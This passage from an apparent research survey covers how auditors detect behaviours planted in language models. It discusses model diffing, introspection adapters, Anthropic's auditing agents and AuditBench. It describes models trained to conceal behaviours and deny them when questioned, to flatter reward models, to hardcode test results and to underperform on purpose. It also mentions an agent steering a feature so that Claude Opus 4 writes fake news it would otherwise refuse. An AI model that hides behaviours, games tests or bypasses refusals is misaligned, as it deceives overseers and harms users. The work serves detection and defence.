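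#### Why narrow training leaves such clear traces

If every fine-tuning example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by expecting baking all the time, whatever it is reading. To test this explanation, the researchers put back the earlier model's value in the direction of δ and left the rest of the fine-tuned model's activations alone:

h_new = P · h_before + (I − P) · h_after, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

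P picks out the part of a vector that lies along δ, and I − P picks out everything else. After the change, the three fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, but two of them became better at predicting ordinary text. The constant expectation had improved predictions on the narrow data and made some predictions worse elsewhere.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, the agents no longer reliably identified even the subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The 91% figure therefore reflects how researchers build test models more than how easily an auditor could find an objective that emerged during a developer's normal training. Minder and colleagues recommend that researchers who build model organisms mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the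 planted behaviour.

#### Reading the differences with other tools

Oracles and NLAs can also describe δ, even though they learned from single activation vectors. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared the methods on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. An agent described what each had learned, and a grader scored the description from 1 to 5:

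| Model fine-tuned on | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Black-box agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The NLA tended to name the kind of text first, such as a blog article, and to mention the subject only in passing. The labels for kinds of text recurred everywhere, so the agent took them to be the main finding.

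Further training on activation differences helped much more for Qwen2.5-7B than for Gemma-3-12B. On Taboo models not used in the NLA's training, it raised the rate of naming the secret word from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen and from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma.

An NLA trained for one model often works on a fine-tuned copy of that model without retraining, which saves a great deal of computing. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), unmodified NLAs produced the secret word at 14–27% of positions in Taboo models. But an NLA stopped working when Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried it on a version of Qwen2.5 that had undergone very extensive further training on code.

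#### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' predictions instead of their activations. For each token, Diff Mining takes the logit, which is the score that softmax later converts into a probability, and calculates

Δ = logit after fine-tuning − logit before

Suppose both models read "For dessert we had", and fine-tuning has raised the probability of "chocolate" from 0.001 to 0.02 and that of "the" from 0.20 to 0.25. The probability of "the" has risen by a larger amount, but the ratio of new to old probability is only 1.25, compared with 20 for "chocolate". The natural logarithms of these ratios are about 0.2 and 3.0, so ranking tokens by the logarithm puts "chocolate" far ahead. Ranking them by Δ gives the same order, because at any one position Δ differs from the logarithm of the ratio by the same amount for every token.

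An auditor reading the model's answers could easily miss this change. Even after fine-tuning, "chocolate" would follow those words only once in 50 samples. Without the earlier model for comparison, a probability of 0.02 would look unremarkable.

Diff Mining repeats the calculation at the first 30 positions of about 1,000 ordinary texts and records the 100 tokens with the largest Δ at each position. An agent receives a list of the tokens recorded most often. The method needs the models' logits but not their activations.

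For the open replication of the reward-model sycophant, the list contained words related to at least a third of the 52 biases, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". Different spellings of "AI" took the top four places. When the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, names of colours appeared. These matched a bias towards colour words in Spanish answers, one of the five biases that the original study had held out of training.

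Kocher and colleagues matched the words to a list of biases they already had. Without that list, an auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know to ask for Kotlin code but would still have to discover what was odd about it, and "AI" only weakly suggests a desire to please reward models.

Diff Mining works better than the Activation Difference Lens when the fine-tuning data is mixed with ordinary text. It found more relevant words at every ratio the researchers tried, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data, and agents that used it scored higher.

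All of these comparisons need an earlier model. Developers keep one, and for many fine-tuned open-weight models the original is public, but an outsider auditing a commercial model usually has neither version's weights. The earlier model doesn't have to come from immediately before the change. Minder and colleagues could still detect narrow fine-tuning when they compared the fine-tuned model with a base model that had not yet been trained to chat. But a comparison shows only what differs between the two models, so it would miss a preference for Norvane that the earlier one already had.

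### Training a model to report what it learned

An introspection adapter, like the one tried on the open replication of the sycophant, changes the target itself. To make one, the researchers behind *Introspection Adapters* fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single small set of extra weights, A, that would work on all the copies. Training minimises

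L(A) = −E[log p(y | x)]

where x is a general question about the model's behaviour, y is a correct description, and p is the probability that a copy with A added gives that description. Because A is the same for every copy, it can't store the answers. It has to learn something that makes each copy report what is in its own weights. In a second stage, the researchers used direct preference optimization to favour accurate reports over invented ones.

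On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter named the planted behaviour in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the next-best white-box tool. The researchers also tested nine models trained to comply with harmful requests written in code. The adapter's reports never mentioned the code, but they did mention the willingness to comply, and a summary of them identified the behaviour in 57.8% of runs.

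The models already seem to have the ability to report. In a smaller model, adding one fixed vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Larger models benefited more from the adapter. On behaviours like those in the adapter's training, the rate with the adapter rose from 37.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

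The adapter's main weakness is false confessions, in which it reports behaviours the model does not have. On two models trained to do badly on tests deliberately, 33.0% of its answers reported behaviour of this kind, compared with 15.8% on comparable models without the behaviour. When the researchers applied the adapter to the original Llama model, it often reported behaviours from the adapter's training examples that Llama did not have. An agent therefore has to test each confession by trying to produce the behaviour in the target model without the adapter.

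The adapter also works best on behaviours that the target model learned after the version used to train the adapter. In a test with two behaviours from AuditBench, the adapter reported a behaviour in 22–26% of answers when it was new, but in only 8–10% when the model used to build the adapter already had it. The adapter could still sometimes detect an older behaviour, which a direct comparison of two models could not.

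## An agent that combines the tools, and what pooling many runs adds

A list of active features or a confession from an adapter gives an auditor something to check. To check it, the auditor has to talk to the target model, often search its training data, and come up with a new hypothesis if the first one is wrong. In July 2025 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which describes an investigator agent that does all of this itself. They tested it on the reward-model sycophant, which Anthropic had earlier given to its four human teams.

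### Tools, notes and the criterion for a win

The agent is a Claude model with three kinds of tools. Chat tools let it send the target a message, hold a longer conversation, write the system prompt, prefill the answer or have the target continue raw text. Search tools look through the target's training data by exact words or by meaning. Interpretability tools show which SAE features are active while the target responds.

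The agent can also use a feature it has found. *When AI Snitches*, Maxim AI's blog post on the study, describes an audit of Claude Opus 4 in which the agent found a feature for misinformation. The agent used the feature to get the model to write fake news articles it would otherwise have refused to write, presumably by strengthening the feature as one would a steering vector.

An investigation can run to hundreds of steps, so the agent keeps notes in a file. Anthropic released the transcript of one run in which the agent had chat and search tools but no SAE. The agent first checked its notes for earlier work, found the folder empty, and created an investigation log with headings for hypotheses, findings, behaviours and next steps.

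The log also shows that the agent knew at the start that the model had deliberate flaws, and that its training had consisted of pretraining, fine-tuning on high-reward answers and reinforcement learning against a reward model. The agent's task was to find the root cause of the flaws and every behaviour that followed from it. A developer auditing its own new model would know as much about the training, but not whether there was anything to find.

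A run counted as a win if the agent discovered that the target knows about reward-model biases, even if the agent never said that the target was trying to get a high score. The human teams faced a stricter test, because they had to list the biases and say that the model had learned to exploit them.

### From a feature to a confirmed habit

In Anthropic's example run, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the target recommends bottled water too often. The agent tested this by asking the target for advice on a trip to Switzerland, where tap water is safe to drink and an ordinary model would have little reason to mention bottled water. The target recommended packing some, which the agent took as confirmation.

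The agent got the idea from the features and tested it in conversation, so the test did not depend on the features being labelled correctly. Someone only chatting with the target would probably not have thought to ask about drinking water in Switzerland. But the answer confirmed only that the target had the habit. A model trained on advertisements for bottled water might have given the same advice, so the agent still had to find out how the habit was connected to reward models.

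### A run of 781 turns

In the transcript that Anthropic released, an agent found such a connection and then partly lost it. The agent began with a greeting, which the target answered normally. It then tried one subject after another and noted the target's odd habits. By turn 30, its first explanation was that reward-model training had given the target a commercial bias.

At turn 126 the agent searched the training data and found more than 175 passages that matched the habits, along with references to the invented Oxford study, "Thompson et al. Oxford 2024". By turn 132 its revised explanation was that the target had learned the habits from fictional research.

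This was close to the truth, but the agent continued for almost 650 more turns. Some were useful, such as turn 606, when a search by meaning found descriptions of more than 25 further behaviours. But at turn 738 the agent noticed that the habits also appeared in conversations about beekeeping, sewing and coin collecting, and decided that fictional studies of reward models could not explain this. In its final report, it concluded with 95% confidence that the habits came from training on fabricated material about almost every subject, including false history.

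The agent's reasoning about beekeeping was faulty. A model that has learned to add atomic numbers after the names of chemical elements will do so in a conversation about bees if iron comes up. The agent mistook this one general habit for contamination in many separate fields. It also argued that the behaviours must come from training documents because system prompts could suppress them, but an instruction can suppress a behaviour whatever its origin. Finally, it listed the target's belief that the year was 2025 as a symptom, though that belief may well have been correct.

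The final report lists 139 behaviours. Many match the planted biases, such as chocolate in savoury recipes, 9-1-1 in answers about law, and colour words in Spanish. Others would fit many chatbots, such as "fun facts" in serious answers. Because the researchers planted only 52 biases, at least 87 entries must be duplicates, ordinary behaviour or mistakes.

This run probably met the criterion for a win, since the agent found the documents about the biases. But its report omits the target's objective, which is to score well with reward models. A developer who relied on the report would remove the fabricated documents and might not ask what the model's objective was.

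### Which tools a single run needed

Under realistic conditions, a single run succeeded 13% of the time. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* gives a range of 10–13%. Each run took three to eight hours, depending on which tools the agent used.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* also compares agents with different sets of tools. An agent seemed to need either search by meaning or the interpretability tools to win. The highest win rate was 44%, and agents did far worse when the interpretability tools drew on data from all three stages of training.

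A likely reason is that the example passages for each feature then come from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the pretraining data, which contained the synthetic documents. The agent therefore sees more examples of the habits, such as a recipe with chocolate in it, and fewer documents that explain them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which training stage to look at, which may be why the realistic figure is so far below 44%.

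If so, the interpretability tools served partly as another way to reach the training data, as the SAE had for the fastest human team. The agent would then have needed one kind of tool or the other only because it needed some way to reach the documents. The agents that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later equipped with an NLA could win without the documents.

### Why most runs failed

The researchers mainly criticize the agent for fixating on early hypotheses. For example, an agent that has settled on commercial bias can interpret each new habit as another example of it and look for brands. In the 781-turn run, the agent gave up that idea only after a search returned passages that suggested a different explanation.

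Other failures were more mundane. Agents often did not read the later pages of long search results, so an agent could run a suitable search and still miss the synthetic documents. Agents also lost track of what they had already done. A notes file reduces this problem only if the agent keeps it up to date and reads it.

Some agents left useful tools unused, and the researchers had to work on getting them to use these tools. That work may have fitted the agent to this particular game, because the researchers developed and tested it on the same model, the reward-model sycophant. When developers keep the changes that produce more wins on one target, some of those changes will help only with that target. The researchers took precautions against this overfitting but warn that the results may still be unrepresentative. The agent's success rate on a new target is therefore more likely to be below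 13% than above it.

### Ten reports and an outer agent

Restarting is a simple remedy for fixation, because a fresh copy of the agent may settle on a different idea. The researchers ran many investigations in parallel and gave the results to an outer "super-agent". It began with ten randomly chosen reports and won 42% of the time.

One can compare this with what ten runs should produce. If each run wins with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n runs wins is

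1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For ten runs at 13%, this is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. The table also gives the figures for 10%, the lower end of VentureBeat's range.

| Number of runs | Chance of at least one win, if each run wins 13% of the time | If each run wins 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 41% |
| 10 | 75% | 65% |
| 20 | 94% | 88% |

So the outer agent won much less often than it should have received at least one winning report. Copies of the same model, started from the same state, presumably share blind spots, but the 13% already reflects these. If every run has the same 13% chance on the same target and the runs exchange no information, one run's failure does not make another's more likely, so shared blind spots would not explain the gap.

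Dependence would matter if the 13% were an average over groups with different win rates. Suppose half the runs had good tools and won 26% of the time, while the other half had poor tools and never won. Ten reports from the first group would include a win 95% of the time, and ten from the second would never include one, for an average of about 48%, which is close to the 42% observed. However, this explanation requires all ten reports to come from the same group, and a random choice from all the runs would usually mix the two.

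The outer agent's use of the reports is a more likely explanation. Let r be its chance of winning when at least one of the ten reports is correct, and s its chance when none is. Then

0.42 = 0.75 · r + 0.25 · s

If the outer agent can't succeed without a correct report, s is zero and r is 56%. If it does as well without one as a single fresh run, s is 13% and r is 52%. It might do better than a fresh run by combining clues from several failed reports, since each may list different habits with a common cause, but then r would be even lower. So if a single run succeeds 13% of the time, the outer agent failed in at least 44% of the cases where at least one report was correct. If a single run succeeds 10% of the time, r could be as high as 65%.

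Recognising the right report is hard. Ten reports contain 1.3 winning ones on average, and half of the sets that contain any winner contain exactly one. A majority vote would be useless, because fewer than one set in a thousand would contain six or more winners. The outer agent has to prefer one or two reports to eight or nine others. Similarity between the copies could mislead it, since several of them may have settled on the same wrong cause and appear to confirm each other. The outer agent also cannot rely on how sure a report sounds, because the 781-turn run ended with 95% confidence in an explanation that was largely wrong.

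More runs would help only up to a point. Twenty reports would contain a winner 94% of the time. If the outer agent still made use of it in only 56% of those cases, and never won otherwise, it would succeed about 52% of the time. It would also have twice as much to read. Ten runs already take 30 to 80 hours of agent time, although they can run in parallel.

In this game, the outer agent could check a report with little work, because a correct report leads to documents that a search of the training data will find. If a model had acquired its objective without any such documents, the outer agent would have to test each proposed cause by experiment, and identifying the correct report could take nearly as much work as a new investigation.

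### Two companion agents

Bricken and colleagues built two more agents for narrower jobs. One, the evaluation agent, takes a written description of a behaviour and builds a test of how often a model shows it. The researchers tried it on ten models whose system prompts told them to show particular behaviours, such as deferring too much to the user. A run succeeded if the test could distinguish the model with the behaviour from one without it.

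The agent had five runs on each model, and 88% of the 50 runs succeeded. The six failures were concentrated in three behaviours:

- promoting itself
- deliberately doing poor research
- writing code that passes the given tests without solving the problem

If all six failures were on those behaviours, the agent succeeded in only nine of its 15 runs on them. It did slightly better when it could query the target while designing the test. Surprisingly, it did worse when given an example prompt that triggered the behaviour, perhaps because it then wrote tests too close to the example. Its tests also tended to have too many measures, too few samples and unrealistic prompts.

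The red-teaming agent looks for behaviours that nobody has described to it, and works much like Petri's auditor. The researchers gave it 255 seed instructions and two attempts at each, for 510 conversations per model, and kept the 60 most concerning. The agent found the planted behaviour in seven of the ten models.

That figure may overstate the agent's ability. It sometimes uncovered a behaviour through the target's system instructions, which it could not have done if the behaviour had been trained into the weights. The investigator agent also identified seven of the ten behaviours with only its chat tools, although it had seemed to need other tools as well to win the hidden-objective game. Here it only had to name one strange behaviour per model, whereas in the game the sycophant had dozens and the agent had to find their common cause.

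The red-teaming agent also leaves the last step to a person, who has to read its conversations and decide which show a real problem. Many of the 60 may look worrying for reasons unrelated to the planted behaviour, so the reviewer has the same difficulty as the outer agent in picking out the few that matter.

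## Which tools raise an agent's success rate: the AuditBench experiments

The agents that played Anthropic's hidden-objective game all investigated the same target model, so the tools that helped them may have suited only that model. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, which has 56 target models, so that researchers can give the same investigator agent different tools and count how often it names the planted behaviour with each. A tool's uplift is the gain in success rate from adding it to an otherwise identical investigator.

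### Fourteen behaviours, each planted four times

The main targets are copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that play PRISM-4, an assistant from an invented company called Nexus Research. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another is sceptical of AI regulation when the conversation turns to a specific law. A third, given a programming problem with no solution, writes the expected test results into its code and presents this as a complete answer.

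The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. For one set of models, they had a version of Claude act out the behaviour in conversations, then fine-tuned Llama on 3,000 of these conversations and 3,000 ordinary ones. For the other set, they fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 synthetic documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had supposedly shown the behaviour.

In their March 2026 announcement of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that these models confessed on about 9% of test prompts after training on demonstrations and about 51% after training on documents. They therefore had Claude try to extract confessions and rewrite any it obtained so that they admitted nothing. They trained half the models on the rewritten answers with plain fine-tuning. For the other half, they used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which also learns from bad examples, in this case the original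 confessions. After KTO, the confession rates were about 1% and 2%, respectively. Both kinds of training included 1,000 conversations that displayed the planted behaviour, so that the models would keep it while learning not to talk about it.

Two ways of planting and two ways of training against confession give four versions of each behaviour, and 56 targets in all.

The success rates in the current paper differ from those in the March announcement because the researchers found a mistake in the KTO data. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. Some KTO models therefore learned to continue past the end of their answer and write the user's next message. This appeared in 20.3% of the 11,060 investigation transcripts scanned, almost always with a KTO model. Such messages can be revealing, so they may have made those models easier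 to investigate. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. In the worst-affected model, the share of test responses with an invented user message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

### One agent and ten guesses

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its instructions are to identify the behaviour planted in PRISM-4. It keeps a research log and a separate file for each behaviour it suspects, and it is supposed to test each suspicion by changing one thing at a time. For example, to check whether PRISM-4 favours Anthropic's staff, the investigator could send the same request as an Anthropic researcher, as a researcher at another company and as someone who names no employer.

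The scaffold keeps prompting the agent to continue, even if it is certain of the answer, until it has written 25,000 tokens, not counting text returned by the tools. The agent then cuts its list to at most ten guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares these with the true behaviour and marks the run as a success if any guess strongly implies that behaviour. A vague guess, such as "the model is biased", should not count.

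In every version, the agent can chat with the target and set its system prompt. The researchers tested a basic version with only these abilities and 12 others that each added one tool. They ran each version 16 times on each target, for 896 runs per version and 11,648 in total.

| Tool added to chat | Targets | Success rate with the tool | Success rate with chat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | All 56 | 58.0% | 35.5% |
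| Scaffolded user-turn sampling | All 56 | 53.2% | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | All 56 | 51.6% | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | All 56 | 34.5–35.0% | 35.5% |
| Petri summaries | All 56 | 30.9% | 35.5% |
| Honesty steering | All 56 | 22.3% | 35.5% |
| White-box tools, average of five | Trained on documents, then plain fine-tuning against confession | 46.9% | 40.2% |
| White-box tools, average of five | Trained on demonstrations, then plain fine-tuning against confession | About 34% | About 34% |

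An agent that could only chat with the targets did fairly well, even though the targets almost never confess. It could identify flattery, emotional bonding or self-promotion without a confession because the targets displayed these in ordinary answers. Training against confession had taught the targets to keep showing the behaviour but not to talk about it.

Tools that let the agent prefill an answer, complete raw text or sample the user's next message did not raise its success rate when it had to write each attempt itself. The scaffolded versions, in which a second copy of Haiku 4.5 writes 20 or 100 openings at a time, raised it by 16 to 22 percentage points. The second copy is no more capable than the agent, so the gain comes from the number and variety of attempts, and perhaps from the second copy's instructions, which give detailed advice on effective openings.

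The comparison also favours the scaffolded tools because the token limit covers only what the investigator writes. One call to a scaffolded tool can return 100 results while using almost none of the limit, whereas 100 separate attempts would use up much of it. An auditor who pays for all the computing might see a smaller advantage.

Petri's summaries lowered the agent's average success rate but changed which behaviours it found. The researchers ran Petri's default scenarios on each target beforehand and gave the agent summaries of the 50 most concerning or bizarre conversations. With the summaries, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone, but its count for a planted concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Deference tends to emerge over several turns, and Petri holds long conversations. Its default scenarios are mostly about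 sabotage, though, and are unlikely to lead a target to bring up animals.

### Training method mattered as much as the tool

The agent's success rate, averaged over the tools, was 51.3% on the easiest type of target, which had learned its behaviour from documents and then been trained not to confess it through plain fine-tuning. The rate was 22.2% on the hardest type, which had learned from demonstrations and then been trained with KTO. This difference is larger than the improvement from any tool.

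Scaffolded text completion was the best tool overall because of its results on the document-trained models. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those with plain fine-tuning and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its average over all four model types was 58.0%, so its average on the two demonstration-trained types must be about 31%. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in about 34% of runs on the easier of those two types.

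A model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's strange behaviour can complete an unfinished report on PRISM-4 by writing something similar to those documents. Text completion then retrieves descriptions of the model from its training data, which a model that learned the same behaviour from examples doesn't have. The same problem arose with Anthropic's reward-model sycophant, whose training documents described its motive. An auditor who chose a tool by its average on AuditBench would be assuming that the next model had also been trained on a description of its own flaw.

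User-turn sampling could also work on models trained on demonstrations, at least when the behaviour depended on who the user was. The model that praises Anthropic researchers behaves normally with anyone else, so an agent that never claims to work at Anthropic won't see the behaviour. In an earlier version of the paper, the agent rarely found it through chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. With scaffolded user-turn sampling, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and in all 16 on one trained on demonstrations.

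When the tool had the target write the user's messages, some of the imagined users introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The agent then tried users from different companies and saw that the target treated them differently. It is a little surprising that the demonstration-trained model imagined Anthropic users, because the first round of its training included conversations with them but trained it to predict only the assistant's messages.

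### White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets

On document-trained models with plain fine-tuning, the five white-box tools raised the success rate by an average of 6.7 percentage points. The two best were activation oracles and a steering vector built from prefills that tend to draw out confessions. Each did better than chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) added little on average for any type of target.

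On the other types, the white-box tools made little difference or lowered the agent's success rate. This is somewhat surprising for the KTO targets, because the researchers had trained them to resist only questions and prefills, not tools that read activations.

Part of the reason may be that the agent could not choose what the SAE, the oracle or the logit lens analyzed. Each tool returned results from the same 50 prompts, which include questions about what the target would reveal in debug mode and which question it hopes nobody will ask. The training against confession used questions of this kind, so it may have changed the target's activations on these prompts. The prompts also have nothing to do with programming, animals or AI laws, and a target that cheats on programming tests may not represent anything about cheating while it deflects a question about its secrets. The agents that later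 used natural language autoencoders could apply them to answers they had elicited themselves, which AuditBench's agent could not do with its SAE.

The results are therefore stronger evidence against these versions of the white-box tools than against white-box access in general. The scaffolded black-box tools also had an advantage because the agent could give them a hint about what to try.

Honesty steering was the only tool that did badly on every type of target. The researchers made its steering vector from two answers by a fictional parenting adviser whose system prompt tells it to play down children's problems. Asked whether it is designed to dismiss people's concerns, the adviser admits it in the honest answer and denies it in the dishonest one. The vector may therefore represent a willingness to admit to a hidden fault as much as honesty, and the steered targets did often admit to faults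 they did not have. The agent saw the steered answer beside the normal one and followed the difference as a clue.

### Evidence that the agent had and did not use

Testing every tool with an agent is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without one. In one test, they gave Haiku 4.5 all of a tool's output for a target in a single prompt and asked for ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In the other, a judge that knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output would help an auditor who didn't know it find it. Some tools that did well on these tests did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they found three causes.

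The first is that agents underuse good tools. Agents that could sample the user's next message typically did so only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat, even when instructed to use the tool often. Agents that could prefill an answer often chose words the target would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded tools solve this by taking these choices away from the agent.

Noise is another cause. For example, honesty steering produced false confessions, and agents given Petri's summaries relied on them and stopped exploring for themselves. Agents can therefore do worse with an extra tool than without it. This often happened on the hardest targets, where the tools gave little useful information but still took up the agent's attention.

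Finally, an agent may see the right clue and not work out what it means. For the model that writes expected test results into its code, the SAE listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is closely related to the planted behaviour. The agents could have given the target an impossible programming problem and read the code it wrote. Instead, they asked general questions about puzzles and programming, which the target answered normally.

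In another case, the agent did follow up what the SAE showed it. The target had been trained on documents to oppose AI regulation and trained with plain fine-tuning not to confess. The agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the SAE. The SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until it noticed that the target was sceptical of regulating AI but not of regulation in other areas.

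If the SAE made no difference, chance would split nine successes in 32 runs this unevenly in its favour less than 1% of the time. But the researchers had 672 combinations of added tool and target to choose from, and luck alone could produce a few gaps this large. The transcripts are better evidence than the count, because they show how the features led to the questions. The count also differed in an earlier version of the paper, which reported no successes with chat alone and three with the SAE, a gap that luck could easily explain. In that version, activation oracles led to 14 successes and scaffolded user-turn sampling to 16, so the SAE was neither the only way to find this behaviour nor the best one.

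The two cases differ in how much the agent had to work out to turn the clue into a test. Features about AI regulation suggest asking for the target's views on AI regulation, and its answers then show the behaviour. A feature about programming formats suggests asking about programming, but the behaviour appears only if the problem has no solution, a condition the agent had to think of itself.

Part of the gap may come from the tests used to measure it. A judge that knows that the target model cheats on programming tests will see why a feature for programming formats matters, but an agent without this knowledge sees one feature in a long list. The test in which Haiku 4.5 guesses from the tool's output avoids this problem because Haiku knows no more about the target than the agent does.

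Introspection adapters, which train a model to report its own behaviours, leave a similar gap. *Introspection Adapters* reports that the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 targets (89%), while the agent that used the adapter named the behaviour in 59% of its runs. The two figures measure different things, since a target counts towards the 89% if only one of many answers is correct. But the difference suggests that for some targets the agent had to pick out a correct report from many false ones. The researchers ran this experiment on AuditBench before the KTO data was corrected, so the 59% does not show that the adapter is better than scaffolded text completion, which scored 58.0%.

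Some later work with the benchmark uses no investigator. *WaXup* (2026) trains models to report their own behaviours, then asks each of 56 smaller AuditBench models 50 fixed questions and counts the correct reports. This makes training methods easy to compare, but it does not measure how much the reports would help an investigator.

### What a success on AuditBench means

Allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient, because an agent could list common complaints about chatbots, such as flattery and self-promotion, without good evidence. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs with the best tool. If every list had ten entries and each successful run had one correct entry, fewer than 6% of all the guesses would be correct. A developer would still have to work out which entry to act on.

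AuditBench does not penalise wrong guesses, and its instructions encourage the agent to submit close to ten candidates if it can find evidence for them. A tool that produces many false alarms can therefore score as well as one that produces few, as long as the correct behaviour is on the agent's list. This matters especially for introspection adapters, which often produce false confessions. The agent also knows that each model has a hidden behaviour, so it does not have to decide whether there is one.

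Some of the guesses scored as wrong may correctly describe behaviour that nobody planted. Llama already had such behaviours before the training, and the training added others. The researchers checked three of the corrected models and found that the models sometimes went off topic or made up facts they could not know, such as how many parameters PRISM-4 has.

The researchers also tuned some of the tools on 12 of the models that they later used in the test. They used these models to choose the strength of the steering vectors and the thresholds for filtering SAE and logit-lens output. All 12 had been trained not to confess through plain fine-tuning, which could be another reason why the white-box tools did best on targets of that type. The model that opposes AI regulation, on which the SAE did so well, was one of the 12, so its result is weaker evidence that the SAE would help with an unfamiliar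 model.

Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when Anthropic released it in October 2025, and 25,000 tokens is a short investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the tool-to-agent gap to narrow as agents improve. A more capable agent would probably write better prefills without help and might think of the impossible programming problem. Scaffolding mostly makes up for the agent's own poor choices, so its uplift could then shrink. The uplift from a tool such as the SAE could grow, and the ranking of tools could change.

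The results may also depend on the target's base model, which is the same for all the main targets. Introspection adapters provide some evidence for this. An adapter for Qwen3-14B named the planted behaviours of AuditBench models in about 10% of answers, and more varied training did not raise this rate. For adapters on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, the average was 25.6% or 40.5%, depending on the mix of training data.

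A failed run counts against the agent only if the target has the behaviour. The researchers checked this by putting each target through 50 scenarios designed to bring its behaviour out, and every Llama target showed it more often than the original model. It is less certain that the smaller Qwen versions have their behaviours. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 Qwen3-14B targets trained on demonstrations and with KTO. Only seven clearly showed their intended behaviour under criteria the team had set in advance. An agent that failed on one of the other six might have had very little to find.

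Kane and colleagues used the remaining seven to test a new method that could help an agent shorten its list of guesses. They fine-tuned each target, and the original Qwen model, on 200 examples of a behaviour related to the planted one, updating only a randomly chosen part of the weights in a small adapter. When they updated 10–20% of these weights, the targets clearly picked up the new behaviour more readily than the original model did, presumably because they already had a similar one. The auditor therefore doesn't need to guess the planted behaviour exactly. For the model that opposes AI regulation, for instance, the examples dismissed safety checks and called for the rapid release of powerful models.

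The auditor needs a guess to write the examples, and a comparison model or other behaviours to measure against. An agent that ends its run with ten guesses could fine-tune the target on examples of each one and see which ones the target learns fastest. Nobody has yet given the method to an investigator agent on AuditBench, and it might not raise the success rate because of the tool-to-agent gap.

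## Whether results on planted behaviours carry over to ordinary ones

Auditors ultimately want to find unintended behaviours and objectives that arise from ordinary training. Results on planted ones, such as those in AuditBench and Anthropic's reward-model sycophant, may be a poor guide to these.

Planted behaviours may be too easy to find, because narrow fine-tuning leaves clearer traces than ordinary training does. Tests on planted behaviours may also make some tools look more useful than they would be on ordinary ones. In AuditBench, for example, text completion did best on targets trained on documents about their own behaviour.

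### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted the same behaviours by several methods and compared how well white-box tools could find them. They used two small models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, with about a billion weights each, and three harmless behaviours: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in conversations about war.

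Most of the methods for planting the behaviour added a separate round of training to a finished model. The researchers fine-tuned the model on example conversations or synthetic documents, or used direct preference optimization (DPO), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. They also tried integrated training, which worked the behaviour into the data for a DPO stage that OLMo goes through anyway. The altered or added examples made up less than 2.5% of that data, so no stage of training was devoted to the behaviour, which is closer to how an unintended one might arise.

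A model that mentions submarines constantly would be easier to catch than one that rarely does, so the researchers adjusted the length and speed of training until models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. For example, most of the OLMo models trained to mention submarines did so in 75–81% of answers about military subjects.

To test activation oracles, the researchers ran each trained model and its original on 20 prompts unrelated to the behaviour. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and asked the oracle to describe the difference. A language model that did not know the answer read the descriptions and guessed what the training had changed.

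The researchers also trained 96 "student" models. Each student started as a clean copy of one of two base models and learned to imitate answers from a model built on the other base, usually a model with a planted behaviour.

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Success with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated training | 10.8% |
| Imitating a trained model, average | 16.3% |
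| Imitating a model trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a model given a separate round of DPO | 6.0% |
| Imitating a model with integrated training | 4.8% |

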